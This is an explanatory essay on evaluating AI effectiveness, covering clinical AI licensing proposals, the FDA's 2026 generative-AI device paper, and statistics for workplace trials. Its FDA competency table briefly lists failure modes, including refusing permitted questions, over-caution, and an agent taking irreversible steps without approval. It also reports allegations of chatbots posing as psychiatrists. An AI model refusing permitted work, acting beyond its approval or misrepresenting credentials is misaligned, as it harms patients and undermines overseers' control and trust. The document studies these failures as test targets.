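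Faster substitutes exist, but so far their estimates are much less precise. METR (2026) used a language model to read 5,305 records of seven staff members working with Claude Code in January 2026, and to estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimates suggest that Claude Code made the staff members 1.5 to 13 times as fast on the tasks they used it for. The researcher who ran the analysis considers this range a soft upper limit and thinks the true productivity gain was substantially lower.

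Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Using standard economic models, Kwa concluded that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output. This estimate is far more recent than any of the trials and suggests a large benefit. But it assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the conclusion. Becker and colleagues chose to measure time on predefined tasks because AI can make code longer without getting more done.

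The size of an effect also goes out of date faster than the reasons for it. A patient who doesn't know which symptom matters may leave it out with any model. A newer model might prompt the patient for it, and researchers could test that step with a few hundred people instead of repeating the whole trial. Khan Academy has since redesigned its product to activate the tutor throughout practice, because students weren't asking for help. A follow-up trial could check whether students now use the tutor more and learn more as a result.

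METR's second trial suggests that people may soon refuse to work without AI, which is a different reason to hurry. Developers could then randomly give some users the new version of a model and others the old one, which is easy and requires nobody to give anything up. But if a new AI tutor beats the old one by 0.05 standard deviations, a school still won't know whether either is better than ordinary lessons, unless somebody compared the old tutor with ordinary lessons while some classes still had no AI tutor.

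## Competence within a scope of practice

A hospital can't run a trial for every use its staff might find for a model, and it doesn't run one for every kind of patient a new doctor might treat. An American doctor passes national examinations, works under supervision for several years and receives a licence from a state board. The licence covers thousands of conditions, and examiners ask about only some of them. Several health policy researchers want to regulate clinical AI in a similar way.

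A *scope of practice* sets out which tasks a licensed professional may perform and under what supervision. A nurse practitioner, for example, may need an agreement with a doctor before prescribing certain drugs. A board that grants a licence judges the holder competent, meaning able to do the work to an accepted standard. The board doesn't establish that the holder's patients end up healthier than they otherwise would have, as an effectiveness claim requires. A licence for AI would therefore be weaker evidence of effectiveness than a good trial, but it could cover far more uses.

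### Two proposals for licensing AI

In November 2025, Bressman and colleagues proposed treating clinical AI like nurse practitioners and physician assistants, whose supervision varies with the task. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, explains in a summary that the FDA's device rules work best for narrow tools from a single manufacturer. With generative AI, one company may build the model, another fine-tune it and others add plug-ins, so it is unclear who is accountable.

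Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel made a similar proposal in April 2026 for AI that makes decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each one. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman argued that AI assistants for doctors can't make up for a shortage of tens of thousands of doctors, because their benefit is limited by the number of doctors available to use them. He gave the example of a rural health centre that has lost most or all of its doctors, where an AI system might take a patient's history, recommend next steps and hand serious cases to a human.

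| Step | Bressman and colleagues | Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel |
|---|---|---|
| Examination | Tests of competencies defined in advance | At or above the human median on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam, plus any relevant specialty exams |
| Supervised work | A pilot in an accredited centre | A set number of patients, with clinicians reviewing cases |
| Scope | Named functions, patient groups and degree of autonomy | Defined tasks in a particular setting |
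| Renewal | Updated tests every year, plus reports of clinical performance | Every one or two years, with continuous monitoring |
| Licensing body | Ideally a new federal board, with roles for the FDA and state boards | A new office in the federal health department |

The median score is a stricter standard than human candidates face, because about half of them score below it and most of those still become doctors.

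Like an indication, a scope names a patient group and a purpose. It also specifies how much supervision the AI needs, which drug labels mostly leave to the prescriber. Bressman and colleagues would also use supervision to help decide who is liable. The supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable under a restricted licence or for riskier functions, and the developer would become liable as the AI gained autonomy.

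The proposals differ on what the licence covers. Bressman and colleagues would license the base model and let hospitals decide which of its licensed functions to allow (Trang, 2025, *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?*). Bergman's licence applies to a particular setting. Bergman's approach fits the evidence better, because changing a model's prompt or tools can change what it does. Bergman also wants hospitals to test AI on their own patients, citing the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used prediction tool, as a warning that a vendor's good results may not carry over.

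Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) welcomed the first proposal's flexibility in an accompanying editorial, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, but thought that some central regulation would still be necessary. They also questioned whether licensing boards could acquire the expertise to judge AI, and asked who would take responsibility for its mistakes.

### From an exam pass to general competence

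When a candidate answers a few hundred exam questions well, the examiners infer that the candidate would do about as well on other questions of the same kind, and therefore has the knowledge and judgement that the exam samples. To license the candidate, the licensing board must also infer that the candidate can treat real patients, including some with problems that weren't in the exam.

For people, two things support the last step. The first is shared training, since everyone who sits the final exams has spent years in medical school and on hospital wards, where teachers have watched them work. The second is that abilities tend to go together. A student who can explain why a patient's blood pressure is falling can usually notice that the patient looks ill, so the exam doesn't need to test both.

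Suppose a board wants to know whether candidates can take a history, which means asking good questions about a patient's symptoms and past illnesses. The exam doesn't test this directly. The figures below are invented.

| Candidates | Share who can take a history | Pass rate of those who can | Pass rate of those who can't | Share of passers who can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical graduates | 90% | 95% | 50% | 94% |
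| AI models | 30% | 95% | 90% | 31% |
| AI models, exam harder to pass without the skill | 30% | 95% | 50% | 45% |

Out of 1,000 graduates, 855 have the skill and pass, while 50 lack it and pass anyway, so 94% of those who pass can take a history. Out of 1,000 models, 285 have the skill and pass, while 630 lack it and pass anyway, so only 31% of those that pass can take a history, and a pass is much weaker evidence of the skill. The first column of figures represents shared training, and the pass rate of those who lack the skill represents how closely the abilities go together. Improving only this pass rate still leaves most of the passing models without the skill.

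Nobody knows the true figures for models. Their scores on different written tests tend to rise together, so a pass has some value. But in the Oxford trial, high exam scores didn't guarantee good results for users, partly because the models often didn't ask for missing details. Medical schools teach that skill, so examiners can mostly assume that a human candidate has it.

*Evaluating commercial multimodal AI for diabetic eye screening* comes closer to testing the inference in a clinical specialty. It tried general-purpose models on photographs of the retina without training them for the task. It cautions that its findings may not apply to other kinds of image or other areas of medicine, and that it probably overestimates how well the models would do in a clinic, where less expert staff may operate the equipment. An evaluator who wanted to rely on general competence would need similar results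 from many areas.

Supporters of licensing can reply that doctors make mistakes outside the exam too. Rittenberg and colleagues compare models' errors to human ones, such as those caused by gaps in knowledge or lapses in judgement. The comparison is reasonable, but a licensing board also needs to know where the errors will occur. Experience with earlier doctors helps it predict which cases a new one will find difficult. But a model might handle a rare disease correctly and then give opposite advice to two people with nearly identical symptoms, as happened in the Oxford trial.

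Supervised deployment is a better reply. Both proposals require it, and it tests actual work instead of inferring competence from an exam. However, it can easily miss rare but serious mistakes. If a model makes no serious mistake in 300 cases, the true rate could still be about 1%, because the upper 95% confidence limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. To show that a model misses fewer than one emergency in 200, supervisors would have to see it handle about 600 emergencies without missing any. If one patient in 50 has an emergency, they would have to follow about 30,000 patients.

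Human residents don't meet that standard either. But a doctor's undetected weakness harms only that doctor's patients, whereas thousands of clinics may use copies of one model, all with the same weakness. The developer could correct every copy at once, which no medical school can do for its graduates. However, the corrected model is a new one that nobody has supervised, and newer versions tend to do worse than their predecessors on some tasks.

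### The FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that adapts these ideas to medical devices. It has no legal force. According to the FDA's page about it, the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no policy change and doesn't set out what evidence companies should submit. It also doesn't address whether the FDA already has the legal authority to use the approaches it discusses.

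The most detailed summary is *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance. The FDA reasons that no one can test a device with open-ended inputs on every situation it might be used in, just as no one tests a doctor on every possible patient. It therefore suggests testing a range of competencies, then confirming the results under more realistic conditions.

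A company would have to test the finished device for its own intended use. The paper describes what is evaluated as "the final user-facing device", configured as people will use it, "and not the foundation model standing alone". The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that a good score for the underlying model probably won't be enough, because the rest of the configuration also affects how the device performs.

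Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that model developers could voluntarily give the FDA a confidential file on a model's training, known weaknesses and test results. With the developer's permission, device makers could then refer to the file in their own applications. The file wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use.

The proposal would make it easier to test a broad intended use, such as answering patients' questions after surgery, where the questions are too varied to list in advance. The maker would still have to state that use, so the proposal wouldn't let the FDA declare a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT or Claude effective.

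#### Two kinds of risk

The amount of evidence required would depend on how independently the device acts and how much harm could result if someone relied on a wrong output. Levels of independence range from giving general information, to directing someone towards an action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone.

In the FDA's examples, as given by Innolitics, advice to use hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash is low risk, while advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care is high risk, even though the device only provides information. Among devices that act alone, one that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection poses less risk than one that orders clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't necessarily make advice less directive. A chat may also become more directive as it goes on, so the FDA would consider realistic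 conversations as a whole.

The same output may put patients at greater risk than clinicians because patients are less able to check it. The FDA also counts too much caution as a risk. A device that sent everyone with a headache to hospital would never miss a brain haemorrhage, but it would fill emergency departments with people who didn't need emergency care.

#### Ten things to test

The first stage, benchmarking, would test the device without involving patients in care. The FDA lists ten elements, and a maker would choose among them based on the device's intended use and risk. The right-hand column gives examples of failures each element could reveal.

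| Element | Possible failure |
|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies | Reassuring someone whose symptoms are getting worse |
| Staying within scope | Giving a forbidden diagnosis after a user pleads for one, or refusing a permitted question |
| Expressing uncertainty | Sounding confident about outdated advice |
| Clinical knowledge | Missing a dangerous drug interaction |
| Gathering information | Settling on a diagnosis before asking enough questions |
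| Calculation | Giving a full dose to someone with poor kidney function |
| Communication | Using terms the patient doesn't understand |
| Consistency | Changing its advice when someone rewords the question |
| Performance across groups | Doing worse with some accents or dialects |
| Acting as an agent, where relevant | Taking an irreversible step without human approval |

Examiners can largely assume that people taking a licensing exam have several of these abilities. Testing against the list therefore relies less on the examination inference than a written exam would, although testers still have to generalise from the cases they choose to the ones they don't.

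The FDA recognises problems with public benchmarks, including that models may have seen the questions in training. Wilson Sonsini describes one solution, which is for independent organisations to keep test sets secret. The FDA also wants the experts who mark the answers to be independent of both the device maker and the model developer. The same would apply to another language model used for marking.

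#### Five kinds of clinical confirmation

Benchmarks may not show how a device will work in practice, so the FDA suggests a second stage. Suppose a company makes a device that tells patients whether a new symptom needs urgent care. In rising order of rigour and patient exposure, the company could:

1. Run the device on stored messages from real patients and compare its advice with what should have happened.
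2. Run it alongside a working clinic, recording its advice but not letting it affect anyone's care. This is called shadow deployment.
3. Have trained actors play patients and use the device.
4. Ask clinicians to judge its advice on real cases.
5. Follow patients who use it, sometimes in a randomised trial.

Stored messages can't answer a device's questions, so the first method is a poor test of how well the device gathers information. Actors can answer, but they know which symptoms matter to their part, and real patients often don't know which of theirs matter. The first four methods also don't necessarily measure what patients do with the advice. According to Innolitics, the FDA thinks confirmation "might not require a prospective clinical study in every case". The trials with users so far suggest that confirmation should usually require one if patients will use the device alone.

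### As good as which doctor?

An open-ended question may have no single correct answer. Digital Health Insights quotes the FDA's suggestion that makers compare a device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". These are very different standards. If five doctors are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority view is right about 94% of the time. A device that is right 85% of the time would beat the typical doctor but fall well short of the panel. Real doctors tend to find the same cases difficult, so the panel's advantage would be smaller.

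The FDA also asks whether makers should sometimes compare a device with the care patients would get without it. This matters a great deal for Bergman's rural clinic. Suppose a typical doctor recognises 95% of serious illnesses and the device 90%, but only half of local patients can see a doctor in time. The device could then raise the share of serious cases recognised in time from about 48% to 90%, if patients use it and follow its advice.

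The same device would be worse than the existing care in a city clinic where everyone can see a doctor. A licence or authorisation based on the rural comparison should therefore be limited to places with a similar shortage. Otherwise, a hospital could use evidence that the device is better than no doctor to justify replacing its doctors.

Wilson Sonsini notes that if a clinician and a device work together, the FDA might evaluate the pair instead of the device alone. Evaluating the pair would come closer to measuring benefit in use.

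### Less proof before sale, more monitoring afterwards

The FDA asks whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in return for more monitoring once it is on sale. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks, having clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watching for a decline in performance.

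Innolitics strongly supports this trade. It argues that a study before sale covers one version of the device and one group of patients, and can bankrupt a company before it earns anything. Monitoring covers real patients and continues as the device changes. The firm has an interest in this trade, since it proposed it to the FDA's advisers in 2024 and sells services to companies that would benefit. It is right that testing before sale can't cover later versions, but monitoring also has serious limits.

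Suppose a device has 100,000 conversations a month and gives dangerous advice in one out of every 5,000, or 20 a month. If clinicians review a random 1% of the conversations, they will find a dangerous one every five months on average. By then, about 100 people will have received such advice. Reviewing more of the conversations that mention alarming symptoms would help, but only if patients mention them, and reviewers still wouldn't learn what happened to the patients afterwards.

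The trade makes most sense when errors are easy to detect and reverse. A device that drafts letters for a doctor to correct could go on sale with modest evidence, because the doctor's corrections would soon reveal most problems. The trade makes much less sense for a device that gives advice about chest pain.

The FDA may not want to make the trade. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that earlier FDA guidance already allowed data collected after sale to resolve some questions about a device's effectiveness, but that the agency has been reluctant to accept this in practice. Lenz also criticises the paper for not explaining how makers should derive their acceptance criteria. Makers arguably need to settle these criteria before they choose a test, and the list of ten competencies doesn't include them, such as how many missed emergencies are too many.

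### The response so far

The comment period ended on 19 October. *GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports more than 500 comments with competing advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two axes in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) but wants the FDA to refine them. It warns that a framework that is too strict or too lax could delay useful products or discourage investment. It also asks the FDA not to extend "device" to software outside the legal definition.

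Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports some lawyers' doubts about the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. States license doctors, so the more a device resembles a practitioner, the harder it is to say whether the states or the FDA should judge its competence.

Clear rules may be years away. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and that key guidance followed only years later. The law firm adds that the FDA's new paper doesn't specify how much evidence each level of risk would require, or how those levels correspond to the three existing device classes. Until then, the FDA may develop its policy through individual decisions.

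### What the FDA has authorised

Sources disagree about whether the FDA has authorised a generative AI device. On 10 June 2026, the Congressional Research Service wrote that the FDA did not appear to have authorised one. But Innolitics cites UpDoc, an insulin app that the FDA cleared on 23 December 2025, as a device with a language model.

The explanation is mostly what was public at the time. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc mentions voice and text conversations but not a language model or generative AI. UpDoc announced the clearance on 25 June, 15 days after the congressional report. McGuireWoods notes that the company itself calls the app the first cleared software with patient-facing language models. In *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), the consultancy Innolitics at first could not tell whether the announcement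 referred to the December clearance or a newer one. Its August article and the two law firms that discussed the announcement all link it to December.

The FDA has cleared UpDoc, a device for adults with type 2 diabetes that, according to its maker, uses generative AI to talk to patients. This is much narrower than clearing generative AI to make medical decisions. A clinician chooses the insulin, sets the starting and maximum doses, and specifies how to adjust the dose. The patient reports blood sugar readings and symptoms. Conventional software then calculates the dose from the clinician's rules and always gives the same dose for the same inputs.

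The FDA cleared UpDoc as substantially equivalent to an older insulin system with the same intended use. The clearance summary lists no clinical studies for the application, although the company tested whether patients and clinicians could use the app safely. An approved plan lets the company add languages such as Spanish and Mandarin without a new application, as long as the dosing logic stays the same.

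Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* attributes UpDoc's success to "keeping the model away from the decisions". But the model still records what patients say. If a patient reports a reading of 113 and the model records 130, the software will correctly apply the clinician's rules to the wrong number. Innolitics considers such errors the main risk from the language model. Because the app needs only a few kinds of fact, testing for these errors is manageable and much narrower than testing whether a model can practise medicine.

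### AI that renews prescriptions

Some proposed laws would give AI more authority. Bressman and colleagues cite the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress that would let AI prescribe drugs without human approval. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, would recognise autonomous clinical AI as a new type of healthcare provider. Some states are using existing licensing law to restrict chatbots. According to Steptoe, Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026 for practising medicine without a licence, alleging that its chatbots posed as psychiatrists and that one gave an invalid licence number.

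Utah has started a pilot in which AI renews prescriptions for stable, long-term conditions. Penn LDI acknowledges that this is less risky than diagnosing disease, but calls independent prescribing by AI a threshold "no one has ever crossed" and questions whether existing law allows it. The scope is narrow because a clinician has already chosen the drug. The AI's hardest task is recognising the few patients who should stop taking it, perhaps because they are pregnant or have developed kidney disease.

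A high rate of agreement with doctors would not show that the AI can recognize which prescription renewals to refuse. If doctors would refuse 3% of renewals, a program that approved every request would agree with them 97% of the time and miss every patient who needed a refusal. Utah would need to count those patients separately.

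## How to write and test an effectiveness claim

Counting how often Utah's software agrees with doctors supports a different claim from counting how often it refuses unsafe renewals. Evidence of effectiveness therefore supports a particular claim rather than a model as a whole. An *effectiveness claim* is a statement that a given configuration improves a given outcome for given users on given tasks, relative to a comparator. The model can remain general-purpose while a hospital, a school and the developer each make a different claim about it.

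### Rewriting a slogan

Suppose a developer advertises that its model "boosts productivity". A county office is considering buying it for advisers who answer questions about welfare benefits. Nobody could test the slogan, because it leaves out whose productivity rises, at what work, and compared with what. The table fills in these parts for the county office, with invented details.

| Part | Question | County office's answer |
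|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Which model, set up how? | A named version, with the office's prompt and a tool that searches the benefit rules |
| Task family | For what work? | Written questions about who qualifies for food benefits |
| Users | Who uses it? | Advisers with at least six months' experience |
| Comparator | Compared with what? | Similar advisers using the rule book and a web search |
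| Endpoint | What counts as success? | Share of answers that two specialists judge correct |
| Size of effect | How much better, and how certain? | 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval |
| Expiry | Until when? | 12 months, or sooner if the model, prompt, users or rules change |

A task family is a group of tasks similar enough to share one result. One way to decide which tasks belong in a family is to apply the rule for separating uses taken from device law. Questions about food benefits and questions about how claiming them might affect someone's immigration status probably don't belong together, because a mistake about immigration could do far more harm.

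The rewritten claim is about accuracy, but the developer promised productivity. Suppose advisers without the model answer ten questions an hour and get seven right. If they still answer ten with the model and get 78% right, they produce 7.8 correct answers an hour, a gain of 11%. If checking the model's suggestions slows them to nine questions an hour, they produce 9 × 0.78 = 7.02 correct answers, which is almost no gain. An office that counted all answers would then record a 10% loss. The office should choose among these endpoints before it sees any results, or somebody will be tempted to choose the most flattering one afterwards.

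### Matching the claim to the evidence

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) offers a method for checking whether a test supports a claim. The evaluator first decides whether the claim is about a *criterion*, which can be measured directly, such as accuracy on algebra questions from a textbook, or a *construct*, an abstract quality such as mathematical reasoning. The evaluator then states the claim in full and compares it with what the test measured. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a short version for policymakers, reduces the method to three questions: what is the company claiming, what did it test, and do the two match?

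Their main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The county office's claims fit the same scheme.

| What the claim is about | GPQA example | County office example | Evidence needed most |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thing measured | Accuracy on similar multiple-choice questions | Advisers' accuracy, measured in a trial with advisers | The questions cover the subject, and the result holds in other settings |
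| A different measurable thing | Accuracy on scientific questions in general | Advisers' accuracy, inferred from the model's benchmark score | One predicts the other |
| An abstract ability | Scientific reasoning | "Understanding" benefits law | The test measures that ability and not, say, memory |

Every claim needs the evidence in the top row, and claims in lower rows need additional evidence. To support a claim about an abstract ability, an evaluator also needs a nomological network, which is a map of how that ability relates to other abilities and to things people can observe. Psychologists have drawn such maps for human intelligence, but Salaudeen and colleagues think an explicit one for AI is still missing.

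An effectiveness claim is easier to support than a claim about reasoning, because the office can measure its advisers' accuracy directly without settling whether the model understands anything. A benchmark score would cost less than a trial, but the office would then need evidence that the score predicts how much advisers gain. In the Oxford trial of medical advice, exam scores predicted poorly how well users did. Public offices also have few suitable benchmarks. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) analysed more than 1,300 benchmark papers and found no benchmark that met all its criteria, which include being realistic and specific to the public sector.

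The method also covers *consequential validity*, which is whether decisions based on a test turn out as intended. For example, a high GPQA score might lead an employer to replace staff with a system that is good only at multiple-choice questions. In the county office, advisers may avoid complicated questions if managers start judging them by the trial's endpoint.

Salaudeen and colleagues recommend that the people involved first agree how much risk they will accept, then demand stronger evidence where mistakes do more harm. They set no fixed threshold for how much evidence is enough, so the same results could justify using a model in one office and rejecting it in another. This is sensible but leaves a lot to judgement. When Uuk and colleagues applied part of the framework to 19 studies of whether people could lose control of AI, three researchers rated each study separately and settled disagreements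 by majority vote. They rated no study's external validity as high.

### A trial in the county office

Suppose the office recruits 80 advisers and randomly gives half of them the model. Each adviser answers ten questions, so there are 400 answers per group. Advisers without the model get 70% right and those with it get 78% right, a gain of 8 percentage points.

If all 800 answers were independent, the standard error of the gain would be

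√(0.78 × 0.22 / 400 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 400) ≈ 0.031

or 3.1 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so it runs from about 2 to about 14 points. The office could reasonably conclude that the model helps.

The answers aren't independent, however, because ten of them come from each adviser. An adviser who knows the rules well will get most of the ten right with or without help, and by chance one arm may have more such advisers. Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect:

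D = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of answers per adviser and r is the correlation between answers from the same adviser. With m = 10 and r = 0.1, D is 1.9, so 400 answers contain about as much information as 210 independent ones. The interval becomes about 1.4 times as wide (the square root of 1.9) and now runs from −0.3 to 16.3 points. The best estimate is still 8, but the office can no longer rule out that the model has no effect.

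A small correlation among each adviser's answers is enough to change the conclusion, and recruiting more advisers corrects for it more efficiently than asking each one more questions. The office could restore the original precision by recruiting 76 advisers per arm instead of 40, at ten questions each. If it kept the 40 and gave each of them 100 questions, it would collect 4,000 answers per arm and still fall slightly short. It could also have each adviser answer some questions with the model and some without, as METR did with software developers, so that differences between advisers largely cancel out. But advisers may learn rules from the model and then do better on the questions they answer alone.

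The office should also decide in advance the smallest gain that would justify the cost. If licences and training cost as much as a 3-point gain is worth, even the narrower interval is inconclusive, because it includes a 2-point gain, which would not cover that cost.

### What happened in Los Angeles

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind with 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for SNAP, the US food benefit. Each caseworker took a test of 45 deliberately difficult multiple-choice questions, and those in the treatment group saw a chatbot suggestion beside each question. The researchers prepared right and wrong suggestions with the help of SNAP auditors, rather than using a live chatbot, so that they could control how accurate the suggestions were.

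| Share of suggestions that were right | Caseworkers | Their accuracy | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 31 | 49% | |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% | 8 |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% | 24 |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% | 27 |

The 21-point gain is an average over ten levels of chatbot accuracy, so it doesn't describe any particular chatbot. More than half of the treatment group saw suggestions that were almost all correct. To predict the effect of a real product, a reader would use the row that matches its accuracy. Nava's chatbot, which inspired the study, answered 85% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. On a sample of 89 questions, its score fell from 85% to 76% when the researchers removed the answer options, which is closer to how caseworkers would ask.

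A percentage improvement can be misread when the claim doesn't say whether it is relative or in percentage points. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, a summary for Nava by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, reports that accuracy improved by 40% on average. That is presumably the relative gain, since a 21-point rise from 49% is an increase of about 43%. A reader could easily think that accuracy rose from 49% to 89%. Giving the rates both with and without the model avoids the misunderstanding.

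An average gain can also hide new mistakes. On questions that most caseworkers could answer alone, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by about two-thirds. Caseworkers also couldn't tell good chatbots from bad ones. The correlation between the perceived and actual accuracy of the suggestions was 0.04. In the county office, a gain of 8 points could mean that the model corrects 8 answers in every 100 and spoils none, or that it corrects 20 and spoils 12. An unaided adviser would have given those 12 claimants the right answer, so a good claim would report how advisers perform when the model is wrong.

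Finally, caseworkers in the trial saw a suggestion for every question, whether they wanted one or not. In a separate 14-week pilot with the live chatbot, Chen and colleagues found that about 65% of caseworkers with access used it, sending 14 prompts each on average, and that use declined over time. If the county's advisers consulted the model on only a quarter of their questions, an 8-point gain on those questions would be a 2-point gain across all the office's questions.

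### Allowing for new questions

The county's advisers will face questions next month that weren't in the trial. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, addressed the same problem for benchmarks in February 2026. Its *New Report* distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the exact questions in a test, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The two estimates may be nearly the same, but the interval for generalized accuracy is wider because a different draw of questions would have given a different score. Among 22 models, some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An evaluator could therefore truthfully report that one model beat another on the test without having shown that it would do so on new questions.

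NIST recommends considering a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method that is common in other fields but that few AI evaluators use. For the county's trial, a simple version would be:

log-odds of a right answer = baseline + effect of the model + adviser's skill − question's difficulty

The method treats advisers and questions as samples from larger groups and estimates how much each group varies. The resulting interval accounts for variation across both new advisers and new questions. The method requires more assumptions than simple averaging, although NIST notes that evaluators can check some of them.

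The method can also distinguish two kinds of unreliability. Several models averaged roughly 83% on each of two tasks, reading small tables of data and judging whether logical arguments are valid. A model tended to get the same table question consistently right or wrong, while its answers to the same logic question varied more between attempts. Advisers could learn to avoid a type of question that a model always gets wrong, but they can do much less about one it gets wrong at random.

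Most official guidance still concerns benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft in January 2026 that covers setting objectives, choosing benchmarks, running tests, and analysing and reporting results. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective. An international network's guidance for outside evaluators (NAAIMES, 2026) excludes interpreting results. But an effectiveness claim is an interpretation, so an evaluator could follow that guidance carefully and still draw the wrong conclusion about users.

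NIST's August 2026 draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, comes closer to what the county needs. It describes a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives, with the aim of measuring a system's real-world impact.

### From one task family to many

The developer probably wants to claim more than better answers about food benefits. Suppose it lists 60 families of office work, such as drafting letters, checking forms and summarising meetings. It draws ten at random and runs a trial in each, scoring each by the percentage of tasks done correctly. The average gain is again 8 points, but the gains vary between families with a standard deviation of 12 points.

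The developer can now calculate two intervals that are easy to confuse. The average gain across the whole set has a 95% interval of

8 ± 2.26 × 12 / √10

or about −0.6 to 16.6 points. (The multiplier is 2.26 instead of 1.96 because ten families give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.) The gain in the next family, one that nobody has tested, has an interval of

8 ± 2.26 × 12 × √(1 + 1/10)

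or about −20 to 36 points. An employer who wants to use the model for an untested family needs this second interval, and it allows for anything from serious harm to a huge benefit. If the gains follow a normal distribution, the model would make results worse in about a quarter of families.

More testing narrows one interval much more than the other. The table assumes that the average and standard deviation stay the same and that the set is much larger than the sample.

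| Families tested | Interval for the average gain | Interval for the next family |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.6 to 16.6 | −20 to 36 |
| 40 | 4.2 to 11.8 | −17 to 33 |
| 100 | 5.6 to 10.4 | −16 to 32 |

With 100 families, the developer would know the average quite precisely but little about the next family. The average therefore can't validate a new use, however many uses it includes. Noise from the individual trials accounts for only a little of the variation. If each trial were about as precise as the county's, the true standard deviation would be about 11 instead of 12.

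An evaluator can predict the gain in a new family more precisely by finding out why the gains vary. Suppose five of the ten families involve work that staff can check against a source, and the model's average gain is 17 points in those five and −1 in the others. The interval for another family with checkable work would then be about −3 to 37 points, which at least excludes serious harm. The evaluator has to choose the grouping before seeing the results, because with ten numbers one can always find a feature that separates the good ones from the bad.

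All these intervals depend on how the developer chose the ten families. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe standard conditions for generalising from a test score. The test data must be independent of the model, drawn at random from the population of interest, and numerous enough. The same conditions apply when the units are families of tasks. Suppose the model has no effect on average, and gains in the 60 families are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 12 points. A developer who knew the results and published only the ten best would report an average gain of about 18 points, even if all ten trials were flawless.

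The developer therefore has to define the set and publish it before drawing from it. A sensible source is a record of the work that offices do, compiled before anyone there used the model. Without a defined set, "the next family" has no clear meaning and the formula can't give an interval for it. Even with a defined set, the interval doesn't cover uses outside it, such as answering phone calls from claimants in distress. The average also gives every family equal weight, and as the comparison of two buyers showed, different weights can reverse the ranking of two models.

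### Keeping a claim current

Salaudeen and colleagues point out that a valid claim can stop being valid as the world changes. The county named the configuration, users and comparator in its claim, so if any of these changes materially, the claim is void until the office checks that the result still holds. Some checks cost much more than others.

| Change | Why the old result may not hold | Check |
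|---|---|---|
| The developer replaces the model | The new version may be worse at some questions | Rerun a stored set of questions |
| The office rewrites the prompt or changes the search tool | The model may produce different answers | Rerun the stored questions |
| The benefit rules change | Some previously right answers are now wrong | Update the questions, then rerun them |
| Advisers get better training or a better rule book | They may need the model less | Measure accuracy without the model again |
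| Claimants start using the model themselves | They are less able to spot mistakes | Run a new trial |

Rerunning stored questions takes little work, so the office can do it after every update, even a minor one. Suppose it has 400 questions. The new version gets 20 wrong that the old one got right, and 12 right that the old one got wrong. The net loss is 8 questions, or 2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 4.8 points to a gain of 0.8, so the office can't be sure the new version is worse. But it can read the 20 new failures. If 15 concern students, it can tell advisers not to use the model for students' questions until somebody fixes the problem. The office has to keep the stored questions private so they don't end up in a model's training data.

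The stored questions measure the model's accuracy, but the claim is about the advisers' accuracy. The Los Angeles trial roughly shows how the two are related. Caseworkers' accuracy rose in step with the chatbot's until the chatbot was right about 80% of the time, then began to lag behind because caseworkers didn't follow all the good suggestions. Going from the most accurate suggestions to medium-accuracy ones reduced the gain by only 3 points, but going from medium-accuracy to the least accurate reduced it by another 16. If the same pattern holds in the county office, a fall in the model's accuracy from 97% to 92% would hardly affect the claim, but the office would need a new trial after a fall from 85% to 65%. Gosciak and colleagues studied multiple-choice questions in one state's programme, so the office shouldn't rely on the exact figures.

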